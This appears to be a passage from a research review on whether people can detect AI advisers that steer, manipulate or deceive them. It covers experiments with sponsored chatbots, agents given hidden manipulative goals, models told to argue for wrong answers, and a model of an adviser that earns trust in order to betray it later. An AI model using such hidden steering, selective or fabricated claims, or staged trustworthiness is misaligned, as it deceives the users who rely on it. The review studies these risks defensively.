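Salvi and colleagues also offered participants a dollar instead of the book they had chosen. Between 30 and 39 percent kept the book, with no reliable difference between the groups. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, this share fell by about 5 percentage points in the three groups where the model had argued for those books. So roughly one in seven of those who had kept their book gave it up.

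This suggests that most people were content with their choice, but steering may still have harmed them. The alternative was a dollar rather than another book, and a reader who preferred the sponsored book to a dollar might have liked a different book more if the model had described it fairly. The offer therefore can't show whether learning about the sponsorship would have led her to the book she would have chosen with an honest assistant.

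### Disclosing the conflict of interest

Requiring advisers to disclose their incentives can make their advice worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) asked people to estimate the value of coins in jars with help from advisers who had seen the jars more closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimates were high. These advisers exaggerated more when they had to disclose this incentive than when they could keep it secret. The people they advised discounted the advice, but not by enough to make up for the extra exaggeration. Advisers may feel freer to exaggerate once they have given a warning.

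Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found in 2013 that disclosing a conflict of interest can also pressure the person receiving the advice. People trusted an adviser less after a disclosure, but some felt more obliged to comply, partly because refusing might seem like an accusation. The pressure was weaker if the disclosure came from someone else or if people could decide in private.

In the bookshop experiment, the AI models used nearly the same tactics with disclosure labels as without them, although they sometimes presented sponsorship as a sign of quality. Disclosure therefore did not make the AI adviser noticeably more biased, but readers still discounted the advice too little. More than half chose a sponsored book even though the researchers had warned them that the chatbot would promote some of the books.

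The label may have helped somewhat. The share of participants who chose a sponsored book was 5.7 percentage points lower with labels, a difference that could be due to chance. The margin of error also allows for a true reduction of about 12 points, which would still have left the share far above 20 percent. The researchers tested the groups with and without labels about two weeks apart, so differences between the participants may have affected the comparison.

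A "Sponsored" label identifies a product that someone has paid to promote, but it doesn't help a reader correct for a one-sided description of that product and its rivals. To correct for it, she needs to know which parts of the conversation the sponsorship affected and how.

### Exposing tactics during the conversation

In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) tested an interface that provides more of this information. They adapted their manipulative agent from *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), an experiment that gave AI advisers hidden goals in ordinary conversations about subjects such as money, health and relationships. Some goals served the user's wellbeing, and others served the system's owner, for instance by encouraging the user to give up private data. Smith and colleagues used only harmful goals because they mainly wanted to protect people from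 negative manipulation. They also note that harmful goals had changed beliefs the most in the earlier experiment.

In the study, 488 people in the United States rated how true eight statements were, on a scale from 0 to 100. Each participant then chose one of the topics on which their belief and confidence were lowest, and exchanged seven to ten messages with an agent that tried to make them believe the statement. The agent ran on Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite.

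For 238 of the participants, an interface called DISARM interrupted the conversation after the agent's third reply with a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. It then tagged each reply that used a manipulative tactic. Users who opened a tagged reply could see the relevant phrase, the tactic's name, how it might influence them, and the hidden goal it might serve. A summary showed how often the agent had used such tactics so far.

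Belief in the statement rose by an average of 15.3 points without DISARM and 3.3 points with it, a 78 percent smaller rise. The difference was half a standard deviation, slightly more than the 0.35 to 0.43 that Smith and colleagues cite from a meta-analysis of earlier methods for preparing people to resist persuasion. The agent may not have caused all of the rise, because people who rate a statement unusually low tend to rate it higher the second time. That would affect both groups equally, so the difference would still be 12 points, and DISARM would have prevented more than 78 percent of the agent's influence.

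Before revealing the assistant's hidden goal, the researchers asked participants what they thought it was trying to achieve. They treated the answers as exploratory and did not report how many people guessed correctly. Other results suggest that many people without DISARM had not worked it out. That group's average trust in the assistant's good intentions was 5.0 out of 7, compared with 3.5 among people with DISARM. After the reveal, people without DISARM were also more likely to describe what they had learned as new, whereas people with DISARM more often said it confirmed a suspicion.

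Participants rated the advice on the same seven-point scale before and after learning the goal.

| Opinion of the advice | Without DISARM: before | Without DISARM: after | With DISARM: before | With DISARM: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 4.91 | 3.93 | 3.76 | 3.15 |
| Well-rounded | 4.54 | 3.66 | 3.20 | 2.73 |
| Biased | 4.30 | 5.28 | 5.55 | 5.85 |
| Helpful | 4.74 | 4.09 | 3.70 | 3.29 |
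| Plan to act on at least some of it | 4.24 | 3.63 | 3.23 | 2.81 |

People who learned about the goal only afterwards thought less of the advice, but their average intention to act on it was still close to the middle of the scale. They also remained more favourable on every measure than people who had seen the tactics during the conversation. Smith and colleagues did not ask participants to rate the original statement again after the reveal, so we do not know whether late disclosure undid the change in belief.

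People with DISARM confronted the agent about its motives in fewer than 5 percent of their messages. They disputed its claims in 28 percent and continued without any resistance in 40 percent. Their beliefs still moved little, so the disclosures may have worked mainly by changing how people interpreted the advice.

The experiment doesn't show that DISARM made people better at telling good advice from bad. Every agent was manipulative, so an interface that made users reject all advice would have produced the same result. In both groups, people became less comfortable acting on AI advice in general without checking it. To find out whether people became more discerning or just more suspicious, researchers would need to add honest agents, including some that DISARM wrongly flagged, and see whether people still accepted their good advice.

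DISARM also had information that ordinary software would lack. The agent recorded its tactic and goal before writing each reply, and the interface used that record. When two researchers tried to identify the tactics in 100 replies from the text alone, they agreed only moderately, and an AI classifier hardly agreed with either of them. A company that wanted to hide its assistant's incentives would probably not share such a record.

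### Higher stakes and unprompted motives

People might resist steering better if they had more to lose than the price of an e-book. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) tested the effect of stakes, though without hidden incentives. Putting money at stake made people somewhat more willing to withhold judgement and improved their accuracy when they had AI advice. But the advice still sharply reduced their willingness to withhold judgement, by about as much as it did without money at stake.

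Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, asked people how they would divide a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed it with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody. People found the AI's advice much more convincing than the human advice, but average donations did not reliably differ: £26 after talking to the AI, £28 after talking to a person, and £30 with no discussion. Convincing advice therefore doesn't always change what people do with real money. However, the AI wasn't told to push for a particular amount, and when it suggested one, it was about the same as the human advisers suggested, so we can't infer much from this result about an adviser that does have a target.

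In all the experiments with hidden incentives, the researchers wrote the adviser's goal into its instructions. This is realistic for commercial steering, because a company could instruct its shopping assistant in the same way. It is less informative about unintended motives that arise in training.

Leading models already tend to tell users what they want to hear, a slant known as sycophancy. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) studied its effects with 1,500 participants and 30 kinds of decision. On average, AI advice moved people away from their initial leaning. A more sycophantic AI did this less, so the slant influenced decisions, but the information in the advice generally outweighed it. However, a sycophantic adviser pushes different users in different directions, while a seller's assistant can push them all towards the same product.

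## Does a more persuasive adviser leave the judge better informed?

An adviser's persuasive capacity is its ability to move people towards whatever answer it argues for. The chatbots that sold sponsored books had a high persuasive capacity. How much a judge learns depends instead on the adviser's truth advantage, which is how much more often it persuades people when arguing for a true claim than for a false one.

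Suppose a mild adviser and a forceful adviser each argue for 100 true claims and 100 false ones. The mild adviser convinces the judge of 60 true claims and 30 false ones, and the forceful adviser convinces her of 90 true claims and 80 false ones. About 67 percent of the claims she accepts from the mild adviser are true, compared with 53 percent from the forceful adviser. That is only slightly more than the 50 percent she would get by accepting every claim.

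A very high persuasive capacity also leaves little room for a truth advantage. Suppose half the claims are true and the adviser convinces the judge of a share *m* of all of them, where *m* is at least one half. The truth advantage is then at most

2(1 − *m*).

An adviser that succeeds 95 percent of the time can therefore have a truth advantage of at most 10 percentage points, because even a judge who accepts every true claim must also accept 90 percent of the false ones.

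The ability to persuade is still valuable in an adviser that is usually right. For example, a good doctor is of little help to patients if she cannot persuade them to take a drug they need.

### Quiz takers and paid persuaders

To measure a truth advantage, researchers need questions with known answers and advisers who sometimes argue for the right answer and sometimes for the wrong one. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, recruited 888 people to take a quiz of ten two-option questions, including trivia and forecasts. 180 people worked alone, 354 chatted with a human persuader, and 354 chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or the wrong answer.

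The researchers paid quiz takers for correct answers and paid human persuaders for getting them to choose the assigned answer. They told the quiz takers that their partner might be a person or an AI, and that the partner's input might not be helpful.

| Persuader | Accuracy when it argued for the right answer | Accuracy when it argued for the wrong answer | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.2% | 70.2% | 70.2% |
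| Paid person | 78.0% | 62.4% | 70.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% | 68.8% |

Claude swayed quiz takers more than the human persuaders did, toward both correct and incorrect answers. But with an even mix of honest and deceptive advice, neither Claude nor the humans made quiz takers more accurate than they would have been alone.

In signal detection terms, the conversations made quiz takers more willing to accept an answer but barely changed how well they told right answers from wrong ones. Sensitivity (*d′*), calculated from these group averages, is 1.06 for people working alone, 1.09 with a human persuader and 1.06 with Claude. The criterion (*c*) moves from 0 to −0.23 with a human persuader and −0.40 with Claude, where lower values mean more acceptance. Quiz takers accepted right answers from Claude more often than wrong ones by 37.5 percentage points, but people working alone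 chose right answers over wrong ones by 40.4 points. The quiz takers' own knowledge can therefore explain all of Claude's truth advantage.

Liu and colleagues also report that quiz takers complied with Claude 88.6 percent of the time when it argued for the right answer and 45.7 percent when it argued for the wrong one. The figures for human persuaders were 85.1 and 35.4 percent. Because each question had two options, compliance with a persuader arguing for the right answer should equal accuracy, but the compliance figures are six or seven points higher. On either measure, Claude was more persuasive than the human persuaders and had a smaller truth advantage.

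Whether such a persuader helps depends on how often it argues for the truth. Claude raised accuracy by 12.2 points when honest and lowered it by 15.1 when deceptive. If *q* is the share of questions on which it is honest, quiz takers gain overall when

12.2*q* > 15.1(1 − *q*),

which means when Claude is honest more than about 55 percent of the time. In a second experiment, with the Chinese model DeepSeek v3, people alone were right 75.3 percent of the time. DeepSeek raised this to 83.6 percent when honest and lowered it to 57.8 percent when deceptive, so it would have to be honest about 68 percent of the time. As the researchers point out, people who start at 70 or 75 percent have more room to get worse than to get better, which may explain part of the difference between the gains and the losses.

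Claude's truth advantage grew during the quiz because compliance with its wrong answers fell by about 1.6 points with each question, while compliance with its right answers did not clearly change. The same happened with DeepSeek but not with the human persuaders. Quiz takers also complied less with either model after it had argued against a right answer and they had stayed confident in that answer. People may have used the questions they could answer to judge how reliable the adviser was on the others, but the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance.

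### Making explanations more persuasive

Claude was arguing for answers the experimenters had assigned, whereas an ordinary AI system defends its own answer. Its developer can still make that defence more or less persuasive. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of varying persuasiveness on 320 people, who used short profiles to predict either whether a student would pass a class or whether someone had a high income. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, which was right on roughly 70 percent of the profiles. Some saw only the prediction, and others also saw an explanation that was neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive.

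None of the explanations reliably changed accuracy. People followed the prediction more often when it came with a neutral explanation than when it came alone, but in an exploratory analysis, much of the extra agreement was with wrong predictions. The most persuasively worded explanations raised agreement less, perhaps because their exaggerated language put people off. They also made people slower to decide.

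A pure acceptance shift could have produced this result. If the AI is right 70 percent of the time, more agreement would raise accuracy only slightly, and an experiment of this size could easily miss the difference.

With the prediction alone or a neutral explanation, 49 of 160 participants did better than the AI, compared with 37 of 160 with the two persuasive explanations. This difference could be due to chance, but it is in the direction one would expect if persuasive text discourages people from overriding wrong predictions, as it seemed to in the grant-screening experiment.

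*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) studied explanations for deliberately false verdicts. In the experiment, 589 Americans rated the truth of 20 news headlines on a scale from 1 to 5, saw an AI's verdict, and could then change their rating. Some people saw only verdicts, and others also saw explanations written by GPT-3. Both groups received a mixture of honest and deceptive feedback.

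Deceptive verdicts misled people more when they came with an explanation. The verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and the explanation raised it by a further 0.32. For true headlines, the verdict lowered belief by 1.72 points and the explanation lowered it by a further 0.72. People who did well on a test of reflective thinking were not measurably better protected.

Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed beliefs more than honest ones. This does not show that falsehood is inherently more persuasive, because people who start out roughly right have less room to move toward the truth than away from it. Someone who rates a true headline 4 on a scale of 1 to 5 can move up only one point after an honest explanation, but can move down three after a deceptive one.

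Explanations that did not logically support their verdict were less credible. Readers can sometimes notice such a flaw without knowing the subject, as they noticed ChatGPT's contradictions when checking facts. A logically valid argument from false premises is harder to catch, and so is one that mixes true premises with a false one. Danry and colleagues imagine an AI telling someone that vaccine production is the leading cause of the climate crisis because two of its processes, lyophilization and chromatography, release greenhouse gases. A reader who looked these up would find that manufacturers do use them, which might make her more likely to believe the false claim that they cause significant emissions.

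### When explanations blur the difference

Persuasive text can also make right answers less convincing. In *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025), Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues collected 3,000 ratings of answers to 100 common-sense questions, such as where someone without a car might listen to talk radio in private. Each question had its accepted answer and a wrong one. People rated an answer from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely) after reading GPT-4o's argument for the answer, its argument against, or both. An earlier study had collected ratings without arguments. The averages below combine the two sets of questions.

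| What raters saw | Right answers | Wrong answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 4.23 | 2.38 | 1.85 |
| Argument for the answer | 3.88 | 2.84 | 1.04 |
| Argument against the answer | 3.00 | 1.91 | 1.09 |
| Both arguments | 3.53 | 2.32 | 1.21 |

An argument in favour of an answer raised the ratings of wrong answers, as one would expect from a persuasive adviser, but lowered the ratings of right ones. The difference between the two ratings shrank by more than 40 percent. The judges had become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, since both ratings would have risen if they had only become more accepting. Adding the opposing argument recovered only a little of the lost difference.

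Palta and colleagues suggest that defending something obvious can make it seem doubtful. If someone argues at length that a bedroom is a plausible place to listen to the radio, a reader may infer that it is no more than plausible. The results for arguments in favour are less certain than those for the other conditions, because the change in ratings in one of the two sets of questions could have been due to chance (P = 0.069). In addition, the ratings without arguments came from different people.

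These raters had common sense to draw on, and the arguments still swayed them. A judge in an unfamiliar field has less to set against a bad argument. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, an opinion paper on the explanations language models give for their own answers, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) note that a layperson may find technical terms convincing where a doctor would recognise flawed reasoning. They argue that researchers who ask people how plausible an explanation is should therefore consider who is rating it. A high rating from laypeople may only measure how persuasive the explanation is.

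In the experiment by Cai and colleagues, the judges were AI models, not people. Plain justifications made them accept more answers without clearly changing how well they told right answers from wrong ones. Explanations written with 41 persuasion techniques were no more persuasive. They reduced the rejection of wrong answers by 12.5 percentage points, compared with 12.7 for plain justifications.

Explanations with stronger rhetoric did not mislead the models more. Threats, rated highest for rhetoric, lowered the rate at which the models rejected wrong answers by 15.2 points, and dense factual claims, rated lowest, lowered it by 14.4. Removing flattery and exaggeration from a system's explanations would therefore not necessarily make them less misleading. Even when a model had called an answer definitely incorrect, it accepted the same answer 36 to 39 percent of the time after reading a plausible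 explanation, compared with 10 percent after reading generic filler.

Two exceptions, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers with explanations than without them. The content of the explanations had little effect on Gemini. Luna became better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but it was misled on a separate set of questions.

### Does information favour the truth?

A more hopeful view is that people are persuaded mainly by information. If more facts support true claims than false ones, an adviser that persuades by giving facts should succeed more often when it is right. Even listeners who do not change their minds might learn something.

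Large experiments on political conversation support the first part of this view. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, studied 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100, before and after a conversation in which a model tried to persuade them of it. The researchers gave the models different strategies, such as telling stories or appealing to moral values. Giving facts and evidence worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was told only to be as persuasive as it could. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Tailoring the conversation to the individual added less than half a point on average.

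Political positions have no agreed right answer, so the researchers could not measure how often people accepted right and wrong answers. They instead checked the accuracy of the models' individual claims, mostly with an AI system whose ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. Overall, 81 percent of the claims were accurate, but the share fell when the models used the most persuasive strategy, which was to give facts and evidence. When told to do this, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025 made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions, and the share that was accurate fell from 78 to 62 percent.

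The researchers also estimated that a system combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training would make 22.1 claims per conversation, of which 29.7 percent would be inaccurate. The average in the experiments was 5.6 claims, with 16 percent inaccurate. A listener would therefore hear about 16 accurate claims instead of 5, but also between 6 and 7 inaccurate ones instead of about one. Whether this left her better informed would depend on whether she could tell the accurate claims from the inaccurate ones.

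The inaccuracies do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made slightly more inaccurate claims but did not become more persuasive. Across all conditions, inaccurate claims did not add to persuasion once the analysis controlled for the total number of claims. Training models to imitate successful conversations made their claims about 5 percentage points more accurate without measurably changing their persuasiveness.

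A developer could apparently make a persuasive system more truthful without making it much less persuasive. But the same results mean that a model that invents a claim when it runs out of true ones persuades listeners about as well as a model that finds another true one.

Newer experiments support the same conclusion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 with people who had strong incentives to persuade, including 56 elite debaters. The debaters had chosen the issues, prepared for about eight hours each, and could win up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points more than a conversation about an unrelated topic did, and the models moved it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Coaching the debaters on the AI that had beaten them did not close the gap.

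The AI's advantage came largely from how much it wrote and how quickly. A debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the models produced 294 words in less than a second. When the researchers restricted the models to human speed and length, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the models did no better than the coached debaters. The models used fewer emphatic words such as "completely" than the people did, so such words do not explain the advantage here, although Liu and colleagues had linked them to part of Claude's influence in the earlier quiz experiment.

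The number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the differences in persuasion between conditions, and the number of accurate claims for 75 percent. That comparison is only suggestive, because it covers 13 conditions and conversations with more claims usually have more accurate ones too. Listeners' reports are more direct evidence. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether listeners felt their partner had lied or made things up (*r* = 0.05). Listeners' sense of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

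This is a problem for a judge who relies on feeling that they have learned something. The models' advantage over people was also somewhat larger among listeners who knew less about the issue beforehand (7.0 points compared with 5.4).

The influence extended to donations but mostly did not last. When people could donate to Save the Children from a £1 bonus, Claude Opus 4.6 raised donations by 21 pence and professional canvassers raised them by 7 pence. In a follow-up about four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation. Five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. The researchers did not test whether repeated conversations would maintain these effects.

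Hackenburg and colleagues think AI persuasion could leave the public better informed if it is more accurate than the campaigning it replaces. Some of the models they tested made more accurate claims than the human persuaders, but others made far less accurate ones. Liu and colleagues cite research in which talking with GPT-4 led to a lasting drop in people's belief in conspiracy theories, while Hackenburg and colleagues cite another study in which language models persuaded people to believe such theories.

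Even a system that made only accurate claims could mislead by being selective, much as the bookshop chatbots did. Information will lead a judge towards the truth only if a false answer is harder to argue for than a true one. It would be harder if the judge could check the claims that matter, or perhaps if an opponent could point out what the adviser had left out. In the political conversations, the models faced no opponent, and listeners could hardly tell which claims were false.

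## Can judges learn from experience which adviser to trust?

A judge who cannot tell from one conversation whether an adviser is right may learn over several whether to trust that adviser. Goldman thought an expert's track record might be a novice's best evidence, and many people use the same AI system repeatedly. But a track record helps only if the judge can learn how the earlier advice turned out.

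Jones and colleagues tested this in four experiments. In the first, 123 American undergraduates answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and said how confident they were in each answer. One question asked which way a helium balloon moves inside a car that accelerates forwards (it also moves forwards). The questions were hard, and participants got only 49 percent right.

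Each participant then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from early 2025, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answer afterwards. The researchers told the model to argue for an assigned answer and allowed it to lie. They told participants only that their "advisor" might not always be correct. Depending on the participant, the model argued for the correct answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's own answer, which showed how much its record affected its influence. After each conversation, participants learned the correct answer (ground-truth feedback).

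The second experiment repeated the first with 128 students who received no feedback. In both experiments, the fifth question was one the participant had felt very unsure about, and the assistant argued for the right answer about half the time.

In the third experiment, Jones and colleagues randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not. The fifth question was now the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95 percent on average), and the assistant always argued for the wrong answer. Some students saw only a one-line hint stating the assistant's answer instead of having conversations with it. The table shows how many students ended up giving the assistant's answer to the fifth question.

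| Fifth question and form of advice | Assistant always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure, conversation, feedback | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Unsure, conversation, no feedback | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Sure and correct, conversation, feedback | 67% | – | 21% |
| Sure and correct, conversation, no feedback | 38% | – | 48% |
| Sure and correct, hint, feedback | 25% | – | 6% |
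| Sure and correct, hint, no feedback | 19% | – | 16% |

People who received feedback relied less on an assistant that had been wrong, but they were slow to give up on it. Among those unsure of their own answer, 61 percent still switched to the assistant's answer after learning it had been wrong four times in a row. The researchers estimate that about 40 percent of people this unsure would have switched by chance. After learning of four errors, only people who were sure of a correct answer were influenced so little that chance could explain it.

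Without feedback, the assistant's record made no reliable difference. The gap between 48 and 38 percent could easily be due to chance, so it does not show that people preferred the assistant that was always wrong. But almost half of the people who talked with that assistant gave up a correct answer they had been nearly certain of.

Conversations persuaded people 42 percent of the time, and hints 17 percent. When people received feedback, a good record increased the influence of both, and the increase was not reliably larger for conversations. People may therefore have learned how often the assistant's answers were right, much as they would with any other cue, without building trust through the conversation itself.

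### Noticing errors without acting on them

Participants without feedback picked up some signs of unreliability. In the second experiment's first four conversations, an assistant that was always right persuaded 83 percent of the people who disagreed with it, while one that was always wrong persuaded 53 percent. Afterwards, participants also rated the assistant that was always right as having made fewer mistakes. Yet on the fifth question they followed the two assistants equally often. Jones and colleagues suggest that people felt sure enough to keep their own answer on a particular question, but not to conclude that the assistant was unreliable.

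Feedback did not fully close this gap. In the first experiment, people gave the assistant that was always wrong a reliability rating of 2.5 out of 7, but most of them still took its advice on the fifth question.

They also could not tell why it had been wrong. The researchers asked them to rate how likely it was that the assistant had made honest errors, and that someone had instructed it to argue for wrong answers. For the assistant that was always wrong, the average ratings were 5.7 and 5.9 out of 7. In the second experiment, people without feedback thought the always-wrong assistant was less likely to have made errors than the one that was right half the time. In the third, they rated a consistently wrong assistant as more deceptive than a consistently right one, so conversations can arouse some suspicion. But a user who mistakes a hidden incentive for an honest error might respond by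 asking the assistant to check its work.

The students earned nothing for correct answers, and they had only five short conversations in one session, which is much less experience than regular users get. Both limitations could make people look worse at learning than they are.

### Human advisers and the advantage of truth

The fourth experiment compared AI with human advisers. Of 386 people recruited online, 263 received advice, either from GPT-5 or from another participant given the same instructions. Everyone received feedback, and either all or half of the adviser's first four answers were right.

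GPT-5 persuaded people on the final question 90 percent of the time after a perfect record and 55 percent after a mixed one. For human advisers the figures were 51 and 45 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. The human advisers often knew little about the questions. Even when they argued for a right answer, they made false statements in 35 percent of conversations, compared with about 5 percent for GPT-5. One claimed that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall. People may have given the human advisers less credit for being right because their reasons were poor.

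GPT-5 had little trust left to gain from a good record, because in the first conversation it already persuaded 83 percent of the people who disagreed with it. After four right answers this rose to 90 percent, but the rise was not reliable. Similarly, *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (Yaniv and Kleinberger, 2000) found that people formed opinions of human advisers quickly, and that a good reputation seemed easier to lose than to gain.

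Jones and colleagues also tested whether models were more persuasive when arguing for the right answer. They pooled 677 conversations in which a model disagreed with the participant and the model's record could not distort the comparison. The models succeeded 81 percent of the time when arguing for the right answer and 71 percent when arguing for the wrong one. This truth advantage was about 1 percentage point for people who were 50 percent confident beforehand and 17 points for people who were 90 percent confident, mostly because people who were confidently right were hard to talk out of their answers. Hints gave no truth advantage, even on questions that people felt sure about, so the conversation seems to have exposed weaknesses in the false answers.

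Some of those weaknesses came from the model. One question described a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day and fills its jar on day 10, and asked when the jar is half full. Models assigned to defend the wrong answer, day 5, gave up in 54 percent of conversations. When the researchers removed all conversations in which the model gave up from the pooled data, the overall truth advantage fell just short of statistical significance (P = 0.053), although it still grew with people's confidence.

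In the fourth experiment, the truth advantage on the final question was 32 percentage points for human advisers (65 percent compared with 33) and 15 for GPT-5 (78 compared with 63). GPT-5's advantage could be due to chance, and so could the difference between the two advantages. Human advisers did worst when they had to argue for a wrong answer after choosing the right one themselves, succeeding 26 percent of the time. This fits Christiano's suspicion that human experts may be bad at deception.

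In the first three experiments, the students who rated themselves as more expert in a subject answered more questions correctly but were no harder to persuade. Those who enjoyed effortful thinking were somewhat harder to persuade.

### Learning from agreement

Other experiments have found that people can learn, without feedback, which advisers are good. Jones and colleagues describe a task from Yaniv and Kleinberger's research in which people estimated the years of historical events and received advice as a year with a range around it. Anyone who knows roughly when the American constitution was written can recognise a poor adviser if he dates it to 1450, and an adviser who offers a range of nine centuries shows that he doesn't know. People can tell much less about an adviser who picks one of two options and supports it with a fluent argument.

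In *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, Pescetelli and Yeung (2020) proposed that people use their own confident answers in place of feedback. When an adviser disagrees with a judge, she loses more trust in him if she was sure of her answer than if she was only guessing.

One experiment tested this by flashing two boxes of dots on a screen and asking people which had more. The software adjusted the difficulty so that people were right about 70 percent of the time. Participants gave an answer and their confidence in it, heard from one of four computerised advisers, and could then revise the answer. Two advisers were right 80 percent of the time and two 60 percent. The more accurate advisers had more influence on the 46 participants, even on the half who received no feedback on individual answers.

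A second experiment, also with 46 people, separated accuracy from agreement. Some advisers were accurate but often disagreed with the participant, while others were less accurate but tended to share the participant's mistakes. Participants without feedback rated advisers by agreement alone. Accuracy still had a small effect on how much these participants changed their answers, but agreement had a larger one. Judges can therefore trust an adviser too much because it shares their misconceptions. This could easily happen with an AI system that learned from people's writing.

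In a third experiment, the advisers were equally accurate and agreed with participants equally often overall. Without feedback, people gave the highest ratings to the adviser who tended to agree when participants were sure, although only the difference from a neutral adviser was statistically reliable. With feedback, they gave the lowest ratings to this adviser, who had mostly confirmed what they already knew.

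Jones and colleagues deliberately removed this source of information. Half of the first four questions were ones the participant had confidently got wrong, and every assistant, whatever its accuracy, agreed with the participant on exactly two of the four. Their experiments therefore show what happens when agreement with the judge gives no information about the adviser, not that people can never learn without feedback. A judge who knows little about a subject is in nearly the same position.

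Suppose a judge is right on a share *a* of two-option questions, the adviser is right on a share *b*, and their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the share of questions on which they agree is

*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*).

Pescetelli and Yeung give this formula to show that a judge who equates agreement with accuracy will underestimate a good adviser unless she is always right herself. The formula also shows how quickly agreement becomes less useful for telling a better adviser from a worse one as the judge knows less. The table compares an adviser who is right 80 percent of the time with one who is right 60 percent. The last column gives roughly how many questions she would have to ask each adviser for the better one to have a 95 percent chance of agreeing with her more often.

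| Judge's own accuracy | Agreement with the better adviser | Agreement with the worse adviser | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 74% | 58% | 50 |
| 70% | 62% | 54% | 200 |
| 55% | 53% | 51% | 3,400 |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | No number is enough |

Recchia's participants were right 55 percent of the time on their own. Pescetelli and Yeung simulated groups of people who learn from agreement and found that the poor performers had trouble telling good advisers from bad ones.

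A judge can do better by scoring the adviser only on questions whose answers she is sure of, if her confidence is justified. But on Jones's questions, people who were at least 90 percent confident in an answer were right only 55 percent of the time, though the researchers had chosen questions that mislead intuition. Even a judge with some reliable knowledge must assume that the adviser is as accurate on the questions she can't answer as on those she can. An AI system may be right about all the familiar facts she uses to test it and still be wrong about the obscure ones she needs.

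### Spot checks

A judge with no feedback can sometimes buy some, by researching a few answers thoroughly or paying an expert to do so. If an adviser misleads her on a share *r* of questions and she checks *n* answers at random, the chance that she catches at least one misleading answer is

1 − (1 − *r*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

If an adviser misleads a judge 5 percent of the time, she needs 59 checks to have a 95 percent chance of catching it at least once. She would need 299 checks if it misled her 1 percent of the time, and 14 if it did so 20 percent of the time. These numbers assume that a check always exposes a misleading answer. If a check works only half the time, she would need 119 checks at the 5 percent rate. Recchia's freelancers spent 20 minutes per question and often failed to find the error. At that pace, 59 checks would take almost 20 hours.

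An honest adviser with a 5 percent error rate would fail just as many checks, so the judge can learn more from the direction of the errors than from their number. If honest mistakes are equally likely to favour a sponsor or count against it, the chance that five honest mistakes would all favour the sponsor is 1 in 32. But at a 5 percent error rate, the judge would need about 100 checks to find five mistakes.

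All of this requires that any answer could be checked and that the adviser can't predict which ones will be. Suppose the judge can check only 800 of an adviser's 1,000 answers, and all 50 misleading answers are among the other 200. If she checked all 800, she would find nothing wrong and would probably trust the other 200 more, even though a quarter of them are misleading.

### Earning trust in order to spend it

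*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models a judge who repeatedly consults the same adviser without knowing whether he is a friend, who wants what she wants, or an enemy. She can learn which he is only from his behaviour, so he becomes credible by consistently giving her accurate and valuable information. An enemy therefore has a reason to act like a friend until he can gain more by deceiving her than by keeping her trust.

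Suppose the judge starts out 80 percent sure that her adviser is a friend, and he gives her ten accurate answers. If an enemy would have lied half the time, she can be more than 99.9 percent sure. If an enemy would have told the truth ten times while waiting for a more important question, she should still be only 80 percent sure, because both kinds of adviser would have produced the same record.

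Whether an enemy waits to mislead the judge depends on what he could gain later. Suppose he can gain $100 by misleading her about an ordinary decision and $5,000 by misleading her about a major one, and she will stop listening once she catches him. He should tell the truth about the ordinary decision if he sees more than a 2 percent chance that she will consult him about the major one. For the same reason, an adviser who earns more from years of repeat business than from any single lie may stay honest without a contract. In Sobel's theory, this is a justification for long-term arrangements.

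In Jones's third experiment, the assistant with a perfect record argued for a wrong answer in the fifth conversation. Of the people who had received feedback, it talked 67 percent out of a correct answer, compared with 38 percent of those who had received none. People had drawn a sensible conclusion from accurate feedback, and that made them easier to mislead. In an experiment with chess players, an adviser also built up trust before betraying it.

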